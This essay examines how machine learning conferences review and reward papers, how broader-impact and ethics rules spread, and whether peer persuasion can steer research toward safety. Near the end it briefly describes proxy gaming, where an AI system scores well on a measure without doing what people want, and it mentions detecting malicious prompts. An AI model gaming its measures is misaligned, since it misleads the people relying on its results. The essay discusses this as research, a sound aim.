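# Peer Review, Publication Incentives and the Priorities of AI Safety Research

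## How machine learning research is published, reviewed and rewarded

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following handwritten rules. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences. The best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All of them use peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before the conference decides whether to accept it. Careers in the field depend on accepted papers, so reviewers' tastes may affect what people study as well as what they publish.

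Employers, funders and supervisors decide much of what researchers work on, and researchers also have their own interests. Reviewers see a project only after it is finished, but researchers who have had a few papers rejected learn what reviewers like and will probably consider it when choosing their next project. Much of the debate about using reviewers' influence deliberately concerns two kinds of work.

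Safety research aims to prevent capable AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), being misused, escaping human control or causing catastrophic harm. *VLMGuard*, by Junlin Fang, Wenyu Chen and colleagues, is one example from the list of journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) is featuring at its December meeting. It concerns software that learns from unlabelled prompts to detect malicious ones sent to models that take in both images and text.

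Ethics research covers the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. An example from the same list is *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, by Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so a lender's model would approve men and women at the same rate. "Unawareness" means the model may not use the protected attribute, here the applicant's sex, to make predictions.

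Plenty of papers could go under either heading, and studies that count them draw the line in different places.

### One paper, from preprint to decision

Suppose a doctoral student and a supervisor finish a paper in April 2026 and plan to submit it to NeurIPS. They can first post it as a preprint, a public version released before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. This records the date of the result and lets other people use it immediately. NeurIPS permits preprints in its 2026 handbook, although its reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. The conference tells reviewers not to look for the preprint and warns authors against advertising it aggressively.

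NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May for full papers. Authors upload an anonymous file with at most nine pages of main text, plus references, any appendices and a checklist about reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. They also choose a contribution type. Most papers are "general", but authors can instead label a paper as theory, work driven by a real-world use, a risky idea with early results, or a negative result, and reviewers interpret the criteria to suit that type. Authors may not send the same work to another conference or journal that would formally publish it until NeurIPS decides.

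Reviewers then bid for papers they would like to read, and the website OpenReview matches papers to people. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs explained that they had come to rely less on bids because they were concerned about rings of researchers colluding over reviews. Many reviewers have also submitted papers to the conference, so the handbook's penalty for a late reviewer is that they can't see the reviews of their own submission until they finish reviewing.

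At least three reviewers evaluate each submission, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Each writes an assessment and scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers are supposed to judge papers themselves, but Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers under a ban on AI help had used it anyway. A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem can also flag the paper for a separate ethics review by people the conference recruits for it.

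An area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, then writes a first summary to give the authors a rough idea of the paper's chances. Some papers have faults too large to fix in time, and a few are nearly certain to be accepted. For the rest, the area chair lists the questions that acceptance depends on.

Authors may reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. The 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the exchange with authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

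Finally, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, checks that they apply consistent standards, and the program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision. Reviewers' scores matter a great deal but don't decide the outcome. In 2025 the chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper against the reviewers' advice, and they rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found problems that the reviewers had missed. For a borderline paper, the area chair's opinion probably counts most.

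NeurIPS sent authors its decisions on 24 September. If it accepted a paper, it publishes the reviews and expects someone to present the work in person. Authors whose papers were rejected can revise them and submit elsewhere. Huang, Mairal and colleagues, in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, give 22 January as that conference's deadline, which leaves four months for revision.

### Why conferences count for more than journals

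In most sciences, researchers aim mainly to publish in journals and use conferences to discuss their work. In machine learning the main goal is a conference paper, and speed is a large part of the reason. NeurIPS took less than five months from submission deadline to decision in 2026, on a schedule announced in advance. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's leading journals, published Divol and Gaucher's fairness paper in its 2026 volume under a submission number from 2024. A wait that long is tolerable for a theorem but much worse for an experiment on a model that its developer has since replaced.

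Conferences also reach a larger audience than journals. NeurIPS has a journal track to give more visibility to papers that journals have already accepted. This year it includes 88 papers, among them both of the examples above. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people on site when its July meeting in Seoul opened, compared with 2,429 in 2017, and general registration sold out for the first time.

Researchers most often get credit for a result by having a paper on it accepted at a conference. Many doctoral students build a thesis out of a few conference papers. Hiring committees and grant panels rarely have time to read everything an applicant has written, so they look at where it was published.

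Some of this is official policy. The China Computer Federation ranks conferences, and MyHuiban's *Conference Information* shows NeurIPS in its top class, A, and in class A1 of the Brazilian ranking Qualis. A dispute in March 2026 showed that NeurIPS papers also normally count in official Chinese evaluations. NeurIPS had published a rule against submissions from institutions under US sanctions, and Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a national body, announced that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count that year's papers as representative work in its evaluations, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers.

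Employers also recruit through conferences. NeurIPS runs a careers site, and FrenchWeb's *ICML 2026* describes trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities scouting for specialists at ICML. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who study the labour market at the research centre Carnegie China, use authorship of accepted NeurIPS papers to track the world's top AI researchers. The conference had 25,677 distinct authors in 2025, up from 9,617 in 2022.

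### How many papers, and how many get in

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 (24.52%). Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an independent tally, lists 1,420 submissions for 2013. Submissions therefore grew fifteenfold from 2013 to 2025, while the acceptance rate stayed between 20% and 26%.

The steady acceptance rate seems to reflect a shared, habitual view of how selective a good conference should be, more than a shortage of space. The 2025 chairs wrote that space played a negligible role and that they ended up comfortably below capacity.

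ICML's growth has been more sudden. The thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* quotes the conference's e-mail to authors, which gives 12,107 submissions for 2025, excluding papers that the chairs rejected without review. The organisers' fact sheet for 2026 lists 24,661 submissions to the main track and 6,552 acceptances, about 27%. A figure of over 33,000 submissions for 2026 has also circulated, but it does not appear in the fact sheet. It may include abstracts that authors registered without later submitting a full paper, though that is a guess. The figure of 24,661 is safer, and it fits Dudík's description of a conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers.

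The main computer vision conference, CVPR, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 19,809 submissions, 5,343 acceptances and 5,096 withdrawals.

The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and cited a post by Denny Zhou saying that the conference had received more submissions than in all previous years combined. The 60,000 figure comes from social media and deserves some caution. If it is right, submissions tripled in a year, even though ICLR had just limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference.

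NeurIPS had 20,518 main-track reviewers in 2025, so at three reviews per paper, each had to write slightly more than three on average. It had 1,663 area chairs, or one for every 13 papers, and recruited more of them than before from people who nominated themselves. The conference's chairs acknowledged that existing reviewers may lack the background to judge new topics, and that even experienced reviewers struggle where a community of experts is still forming. Parts of safety research are new enough that their expert communities are still forming.

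### Refusal, disclosure and reward

There are three routes by which reviewing could steer research toward safety or ethics. Conferences already have some machinery for each.

The bluntest way a conference can influence research is to refuse papers. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity. Less obvious cases go to ethics review, for which NeurIPS reported a pool of 641 reviewers in 2025. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. They may do so in extreme cases, however good the science is. Because refusal comes after the work is finished, it can change what people study only if they expect it.

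Disclosure rules shift effort from reviewers to authors, who have to describe, or at least consider, the possible harms of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS required a broader impact statement on the possible social consequences of the research. Authors now fill in the checklist instead of writing a separate section, and reviewers are asked in the handbook to reward them for being open about limitations and harms. Some requirements are more specific. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its May newsletter that every dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track must now include "responsible AI" information in a machine-readable file. The hope is that researchers who have to describe a harm, or people who read about it, will do something about it.

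Reward works on the next project. If papers on some subject win acceptance, prizes or a stage, other researchers may move toward it. Organisers have several ways of arranging this:

- They can open a separate track. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions to its first track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. The May newsletter also gave studies that check whether published results hold up an official track for 2026.
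- They can choose workshops, the smaller meetings on particular themes that run alongside the conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals. It asked reviewers to consider broader impacts as well as scientific merit, and it tried to balance research areas.
- They can give prizes. ICML's 2026 award for a position paper went to an argument that techniques for making AI safe are turning into tools of censorship, as reported in 鉅亨網's *ICML 2026開幕 擴散模型包攬大獎 DeepSeek成為焦點* (2026). A prize of this kind draws attention to safety research while criticising it.

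Most reward is unplanned and comes through the scores reviewers give for significance. A reviewer who thinks a subject is unimportant can give a paper a low score without objecting to its methods, and a few thousand such judgements can favour some subjects over others without anyone having chosen that policy. The NeurIPS handbook comes close to acknowledging this when it tells area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", which helps papers on mainstream approaches. It asks them to correct for the bias and to encourage risk. The 2026 call for papers gives some indication of which subjects are in fashion. It lists 21 topics, including "socio-technical aspects of AI", but has no separate entry for safety, although authors may submit work that fits none of the listed categories.

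## The case for making reviewers weigh harm to society

Reviewers already favour some subjects over others, mostly without meaning to. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) proposed that reviewers use this influence deliberately, to make computing researchers face the harm their work might do. Its twelve authors first posted the proposal in March 2018 as members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. NeurIPS later quoted the proposal in its guidelines, and several other conferences copied NeurIPS.

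### The 2018 proposal

Hecht and colleagues began by observing that computer scientists' papers, grant proposals and press releases describe the good an invention will do and rarely mention anything else. Someone automating part of a job promises to relieve workers of "time-consuming" tasks but leaves out what happens to the workers. People who build generative models praise the quality of the fake video. Hecht and colleagues compared this to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but not their side effects.

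Their long list of neglected harms included lost jobs, lost privacy, crowdwork that pays less than the minimum wage, and road deaths linked to mobile devices. None involved an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, so the proposal bears more directly on ethics research than on safety research, though the mechanism could serve either.

The proposed change is small. Reviewers would insist that authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Since papers already describe many positive impacts, this mostly means asking for the negative ones. Authors would have to support their claims with research from inside or outside computing, or with reporting from reputable media. The discussion could go in a section near the end of the paper, beside the one on limitations.

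Hecht and colleagues suggested a starting rule for deciding which harms are "reasonable" to expect, which is that a paper should address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. Reviewers can apply this rule easily, but it directs their attention to harms that journalists have already found. Hecht and colleagues also invited readers to try the idea on the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to adopt it, and to cite the post as justification.

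If research would do more harm than good, the proposal asks authors to first describe the technology, policy or further research that could make the benefits outweigh the harm. If nothing could, the proposal wants reviewers to be very critical of a grant application for that research, because taxpayers should not have to fund work that will hurt them. Conferences should still publish such a paper, even if its reviewers and authors agree that it is harmful on balance. But when universities and companies later decide whom to hire and promote, they should hold it against someone who "continuously chooses to conduct anti-social research", much as they would plagiarism.

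Reviewers could still reject a paper for what it left out. One example is a hypothetical study that predicts illness from people's behaviour or social media posts. If it ignored privacy, security and discrimination, reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its impact. If it discussed these issues rigorously, they could accept it. A convincing argument that the benefits outweighed the harms would be advisable but not required.

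It may not be obvious how a few paragraphs at the end of a paper would change what people study. Another example, about a researcher who builds a new system for crowdwork, helps to show the intended chain of events:

1. She expects reviewers to ask about low pay, so she reads about it before she submits.
2. Because she must describe the problem in print, she has a reason to design the system so that it limits the problem, or at least to check that the system is still useful at higher wages.
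3. If she can't solve the problem herself, she names what would, such as minimum wage laws adapted to contract work.
4. Other researchers then have an acknowledged problem to work on and a better chance of credit for solving it.

Every step in this argument is a prediction. Hecht and colleagues called their idea a hypothesis and offered no data on whether reviewers' demands change researchers' plans. The weakest step seems to be the one from describing a harm to choosing a different project, because writing a few paragraphs takes an afternoon and a new project can take a year. Judging researchers' careers by the projects they choose would influence that choice much more, but conferences don't control hiring or tenure.

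### How the idea became policy

In 2020, NeurIPS became the first big machine learning conference to require a broader impact statement. The statement had to cover both good and bad effects, although authors could write that the question did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the impacts adequately, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The chairs also sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews, and rejected four of them.

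NeurIPS adopted the disclosure that Hecht and colleagues had proposed but weakened the penalty for leaving it out. It also added an ethics check that could lead to rejection, which they had not asked for.

Some researchers greeted the 2020 rule with confusion, scepticism or hostility, according to Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review the following year. Her account appears in CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), the record of a workshop for conference organisers. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist for 2021. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) still quote the 2018 proposal's warning that researchers can no longer "simply assume" their work will benefit the world.

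Other conferences borrowed from NeurIPS:

- The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language processing, began ethics review in 2021. Its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one.
- CVPR adapted its 2022 guidelines from the NeurIPS guidelines of the year before.
- ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines are an adaptation of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics.

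By August 2020, ICLR had a Code of Ethics that drew on existing professional codes, including the ACM's. Under the code, researchers should minimise negative consequences and, when groups' interests conflict, give more weight to the needs of the less advantaged.

The ACM was less receptive. An incoming chair of the opinion section of its magazine, Communications of the ACM, wrote that the society had not given the proposal the prominence it deserved. By then the ACM had disbanded the academy that produced the proposal.

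### What the rules of 2026 require

Authors must now do something about ethics at most of these conferences, but seldom have to write an essay on harm.

- Besides the checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to consider negative impacts, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. That discussion has to fit within the page limit. The 2020 statement did not count toward it.
- ICLR, for papers submitted in September 2026, requires all authors to read its Code of Ethics and acknowledge it. They may add an ethics statement of up to one page.
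- ICML expects a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with the work, with a thoughtful discussion of them. It strongly encourages authors to suggest remedies where they can.
- CVPR urges authors to consult its ethics guidelines. It also asks reviewers to count a discussion of societal impact in CVPR's reviewing guidance as a point in a paper's favour.
- ACL Rolling Review requires a section on limitations and leaves a section on ethics optional. Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, ACL's conferences have also published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

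Conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they expect to do so rarely. In its May call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described their work as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserved rejection for gross violations of its Code of Ethics. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. CVPR reserves rejection for "grave ethical issues" in exceptional circumstances, and the European computer vision conference ECCV has the same rule. ICLR's written policy is broader, since it may refuse work that violates its code "at any point". ECML PKDD, a European machine learning and data mining conference, claims the same right in almost identical words.

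These powers of last resort probably matter less than ordinary scores. The NeurIPS review form reserves the top overall score for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and it lists such considerations as one example of what earns the lowest. If a paper fails to discuss dual use, meaning harmful uses of a method that also has legitimate ones, the handbook requires the reviewer to decide whether to ask for a revision or to reject the paper and encourage the authors to try another conference. NeurIPS can therefore still reject a paper for not discussing harms, much as Hecht and colleagues wanted, but this is left to the reviewer's discretion.

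The NeurIPS Code of Ethics mostly covers the harms that ethics research studies. It lists eight areas of particular concern, including discrimination, surveillance, deception and damage to the environment. Its safety entry covers technology that could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. No entry mentions an AI system escaping human control, so a reviewer who thought a paper increased that risk would have to interpret the safety entry broadly to object.

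### Why supporters think conferences can do this

Conferences have leverage because researchers need them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from companies, universities, civil society and the media, makes this argument in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). A conference that sets a condition for publication is therefore likely to get at least formal compliance.

Prunkl and colleagues, all then at Oxford, added that AI researchers know things that others don't, such as the technical limits of a method, and can often see its applications before anyone has built them. Impact statements can be useful even if no paper is rejected. If researchers describe the risks this early, regulators gain time to respond, and other researchers can look for remedies. Collected across a conference, the statements might also show where experts agree and disagree about the risks. Over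 the years, students who had to think about impact might choose different subjects when they led their own groups.

The Partnership on AI proposed dividing the work. Ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the authors had engaged with the consequences of their research, just as they judge whether authors have engaged with earlier research. A separate panel with varied expertise would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish as it stood. The panel could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages or restrict the code to people it had vetted.

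The division exists because authors will describe fewer risks if a conference rejects papers for the risks they describe. The organisation warned that companies might also steer attention toward minor problems and away from those in their core business. Unless authors can safely give a full and candid account, the conference will learn little from what they write.

Prunkl and colleagues supported the NeurIPS rule but thought its success was "by no means guaranteed", and that conferences should keep such rules only if the benefits proved larger than the drawbacks. They also noted that conferences review only finished work, whereas university ethics boards and funders examine a project before it begins. The Partnership on AI accordingly advised the heads of research groups to discuss consequences when a project is still an idea, so that conference review would serve as a last check.

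### Do reviewers know enough?

In *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, Williams and Gilbert (2019) responded to Hecht and colleagues by questioning whether most of the researchers who would weigh harm to society know enough about history or activist movements to recognise crucial effects on marginalised people. Drawing on feminist theory and disability studies, they used case studies to bring "situated knowledges", or what people understand because of their position in society, into research ethics.

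One of the 2018 examples is a device that lets disabled people do something without a human helper. Hecht and colleagues would have its inventor discuss the helpers' lost jobs and the users' lost companionship, but a disabled user might care more about something else.

An earlier experiment, described by Prunkl and colleagues, gives the doubt some support. Owen and Goldberg studied nanoscientists who had to list the possible risks of their projects when applying to a British funder. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged more with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

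The usual reply is to add specialist reviewers, as NeurIPS does, and to train the others. Participants in the workshop that CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute organised wanted training built around exercises instead of lectures, though they expected only small improvements from it. They also wanted conferences to invite people affected by AI systems and pay their travel costs.

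Ethicists can help only with the papers that ordinary reviewers flag, and a reviewer who does not recognise a harm will not flag it. Williams and Gilbert's doubt is about this first review, so recruiting more ethicists for the second would not resolve it.

### Can anyone foresee the consequences?

The effects of some papers are much easier to foresee than those of others. The Partnership on AI contrasted a system that predicts people's social and economic behaviour, which has a limited range of uses, with a new version of gradient descent (the standard procedure for training models), which could be used in almost anything.

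Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits. They argued that if researchers can foresee a project's benefits well enough to describe them in a grant application, they can also discuss its potential harms. They added that many harms were predictable, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. The comedian Kumail Nanjiani had complained that technology companies showed him alarming inventions and had no answer when he asked about the dangers. Hecht and colleagues wrote that if he could think of these questions, computer scientists could too.

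The appeal to consistency is fair but insufficient, because an author could also be consistent by deleting the claims about benefits. That would make the paper more honest, but readers would still not learn about its risks. The examples of predictable harm are better evidence, though they come from applications whose uses were fairly obvious.

A more modest reply is to narrow the task. The Partnership on AI advised authors to discuss only what their own paper adds and to cite others on the general dangers of the technology. ICML has narrowed it further by not requiring authors to deal comprehensively with unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is a sensible limit, and reviewers would still tend to catch foreseeable harms, such as those of a biased hiring tool. But it also excuses much of the research that makes AI systems more capable across the board, such as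 work on better training methods, which is where many safety researchers see the greatest danger.

### Should reviewers judge only the science?

Some researchers think that reviewers should not weigh harm. At meetings the Partnership on AI held before writing its recommendations, they said consequences were outside their remit and that they wanted to concentrate on scientific progress. Raji called a similar attitude the "over-the-wall" view of research, in which scientists hand their results to engineers, who turn them into tools and take responsibility for what happens next.

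There are reasonable arguments against making reviewers weigh harm to society. A reviewer can check a proof or an experiment against the paper, but harm depends on what other people do later. Reviewers with opposed politics may never agree on whether a surveillance tool is good for society, even if they can agree that a proof is correct. Prunkl and colleagues listed polarisation of the research community among the dangers of impact requirements. Giving reviewers the power to reject sound work could also keep true and useful results out of print.

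A dispute at the computer networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015 shows how hard the judgement can be. Researchers had measured internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test whether websites were reachable. The program committee debated the paper at length, then published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues observed that a community will struggle to enforce norms it has not agreed on.

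Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) criticised journals for judging work purely on scientific merit and ignoring its social context. One of its examples was a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, which the publisher Springer turned down after researchers protested. The protesters objected to flawed methods as well as racial bias, so a careful review of the science might have been enough to stop the paper. This makes the example weaker evidence against the soundness view than it first appears.

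Reviewers already judge more than soundness, because scoring a paper for significance requires an opinion about what is worth knowing. Hecht and colleagues also presented their demand as a matter of rigour. A grant proposal is one-sided if it claims that a robot will make home care cheaper but omits the carers who would lose their jobs, and asking for the other side is normal reviewing. Raji added that research is often not separate from its commercial use, since companies now do or share in much of it, and that some ethical problems arise in the research itself, for example in how a team obtained its data.

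These arguments justify asking authors for a balanced account, but they give much weaker support for rejecting a sound paper because of how others may use it. On that point, Hecht and colleagues were closer to their opponents than the NeurIPS and ICLR rules are.

ACL has tried to separate ethical review from scientific review. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers are supposed to leave the science to others and look only for "substantial" ethical issues, meaning an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of the field. This protects authors from one reviewer's personal politics. But if an entire field is doing something dangerous, reviewers who judge papers by its current norms will not flag the danger.

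### Can an overloaded system take on more?

The Partnership on AI acknowledged that its recommendations would add to reviewers' already heavy load and that researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. Authors also lose research time just before a deadline.

Supporters answer that most papers need very little discussion of harm. The Partnership on AI wanted larger contributions to include more discussion, so a small improvement on a known method might need only a sentence citing earlier work on its risks. For harder cases, it suggested a shared database of experts whom conferences could call on. Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to paste in standard text. They discouraged this but thought it would still be better than never mentioning harm.

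Specialists could not weigh the harms of every submission, so most of this work will get done only if ordinary reviewers do it. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to read up to five papers. At that limit, a pool as large as the one it had in 2025 could write at most about 3,200 ethics reviews, or roughly one for every seven submissions that year.

Conferences have kept the burden down with checklists, optional statements and exemptions for speculative harms. But a requirement that authors can meet in ten minutes gives them little reason to choose a different project. Prunkl and colleagues expected authors pressed for time to focus on the article itself, especially when the impact statement has little effect on acceptance. They suggested making the statements count in peer review, which would give authors a stronger reason to take them seriously but would also give reviewers more work.

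## The case that convincing peers is the least bad way to set priorities

Hecht and colleagues wanted conferences to demand something new from authors. People who want more safety research could instead leave the rules alone and try to persuade the researchers who do the reviewing that safety problems deserve their time. The reasoning behind this owes less to faith in reviewers than to doubts about everyone else who might do the choosing:

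1. Money and able people are scarce, so someone has to judge which problems matter.
2. The people able to judge technical work are mostly other researchers.
3. Funders, companies, governments and online communities have worse faults as judges.
4. So people who want more safety research should persuade their peers.

These steps come from people who wrote decades apart and for different purposes. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued in 1962 that scientists were the only competent judges of science and that politics and business were worse ones. A year later, the physicist Alvin Weinberg insisted that society could not avoid choosing between fields. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, came close to the conclusion when he set out to win over the machine learning community. *A Defense of Peer Review* (Elton, 2024) makes a similar "least bad" comparison at the start, quoting Timothy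 Bates of the University of Edinburgh, who thinks peer review is like democracy, "bad, but better than anything else".

### Polanyi's republic

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) uses the example of a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle to explain how thousands of scientists cooperate with nobody in charge. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If the helpers work in sight of one another, each can watch one part of the puzzle and add a piece as soon as someone else's move makes it possible. A manager who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could work out.

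Scientists keep track of overall progress by reading each other's results. They pick problems that suit their abilities and judge importance by the standards of their profession. Polanyi held that a contribution had to be plausible and have scientific value, which combined accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject itself. A contribution also earned merit for being original. Polanyi thought science needed both the conformity produced by requiring plausibility and value and the dissent encouraged by rewarding originality.

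But no scientist understands more than a small part of science, so it isn't obvious how scientists could agree on what is good. Polanyi's answer was "overlapping neighbourhoods". Specialists can judge their own field and those next to it, and the specialists there can judge a little further, so chains of competent judgement run from astronomy to medicine. The opinion that forms along these chains controls appointments, journals and textbooks. Polanyi thought it should also control grants, moving money from exhausted fields to growing ones.

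Polanyi's evidence came largely from British university administration. In 1945 the committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society to help it correct imbalances between subjects, and the society's committees drew up lists of neglected ones. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Manchester University, where he taught, had appointed four successive professors of physics by taking the most eminent person it could attract. Each came from a different rare speciality, including Ernest Rutherford, who worked on radioactivity. This is thin evidence that planning can't work. The Royal Society's committees also consisted of scientists, so their failure is stronger evidence against ranking subjects by committee than against letting outsiders set priorities.

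Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work for a time. He thought this risk worth taking because politics and business "play havoc" with appointments and grants where scientific opinion is weak.

Polanyi would probably have disliked how safety advocates could use his argument. He was arguing against people in Britain who wanted to steer research toward public welfare, which he called impossible: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Someone who wants more safety research because society needs it is trying to shape science, so they have to reject Polanyi's conclusion that this is impossible, even if they agree that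 scientists should judge each other's work.

That seems defensible. Foreseeing the uses of an abstract theory forty years ahead is much harder than foreseeing how a model already on sale might fail. Polanyi also set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, and companies now do much of the research on AI. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) recommends a similar compromise, which is to take Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but state his main conclusions more moderately.

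### Experts judging their own field

Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had watched the American government's spending on research and development grow from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he expected the growth to end. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) warned that if scientists refused to rank their fields, the appropriations committees of Congress would do it for them. The article appeared in the same journal as Polanyi's essay and amounts to a reply, though it doesn't mention him.

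Weinberg agreed that only experts could say whether a field was ripe for progress and whether the people in it were any good. He called these internal criteria. To decide how much support a field deserved, he added three external ones:

- technological merit, or whether the research serves a worthwhile technical goal
- scientific merit, which he measured by how much a field illuminates the fields around it
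- social merit, or relevance to human welfare and values.

He thought experts were bad at applying external criteria to their own work because an oceanographer, for example, sees oceanography as more important than anything else. On a panel of specialists, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant" are usually the same people. He saw a similar fault in journals, where referees check whether a paper follows the rules of the field but not whether those rules are valid.

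Machine learning reviewers are open to the same criticism. They can tell whether an experiment with a new training method is sound, but if they all develop training methods themselves, they are unlikely to ask whether anyone should want a better one. The criticism also applies to safety researchers, since a panel made up entirely of them would presumably find that safety research deserved more money.

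Weinberg's modest remedy was to put people from neighbouring fields on every panel, so that low-energy physicists, for example, would help judge high-energy physics. Polanyi could have accepted this, since it applies his idea of overlapping neighbourhoods to the makeup of panels. They disagreed about social merit, which has to be judged from outside science. Weinberg acknowledged that it was hard to say who should define a society's values.

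He then graded five fields, and the results show how difficult this is. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. He thought high-energy physics had first-rate people and plenty to do, but rated it poorly on all three external criteria. He said nuclear energy, his own field, deserved strong support, though he admitted that he was not unbiased. In *Two Open Letters*, a published exchange with Weinberg, the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted the three criteria but argued that Weinberg had misapplied them to high-energy physics.

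Weinberg made an exception for cheap research, which he would support on internal criteria alone. A doctoral student's theory project would qualify, whatever outsiders thought of the topic. His objection is strongest where research needs a lot of money and talent, as training the largest AI models does.

Given Weinberg's argument, the claim that only researchers can judge technical work holds well for whether the work is good, but less well for whether it matters. Peers have useful knowledge about a project's importance, but they also have a stake in the answer, and researchers from neighbouring fields may be better judges than the specialists.

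### Winning over machine learning researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was written for mainstream machine learning researchers. It describes problems in four areas: making models robust to unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning to reduce outside dangers such as cyberattacks.

They also explained why companies and regulators could not be relied on to deal with these problems alone. Boeing made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Strong safety rules nearly always follow a catastrophe, and lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can delay them. A large community of safety researchers would make safe systems cheaper to build, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. Regulators could also set higher standards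 if researchers had already worked out how to meet them.

Hendrycks described the strategy in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety, because the problems needed thousands of people and there were few safety researchers. He planned to recruit them by offering "interesting problems" and trying to make safety work prestigious, rather than through philosophical arguments about alignment.

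This affected how Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote the paper. They left out the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) because most academics would not consider research aimed only at AGI. They hinted at threats to humanity's survival or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks also told the alignment community to stop sneering at people whose work helped with both present and future dangers.

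One of those people might work on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Reviewers already liked the topic. Hendrycks considered it necessary for addressing a less familiar problem, proxy gaming, in which an AI system scores well on a measure of what people want without doing what they want. A researcher could make progress on robustness without an opinion about catastrophe.

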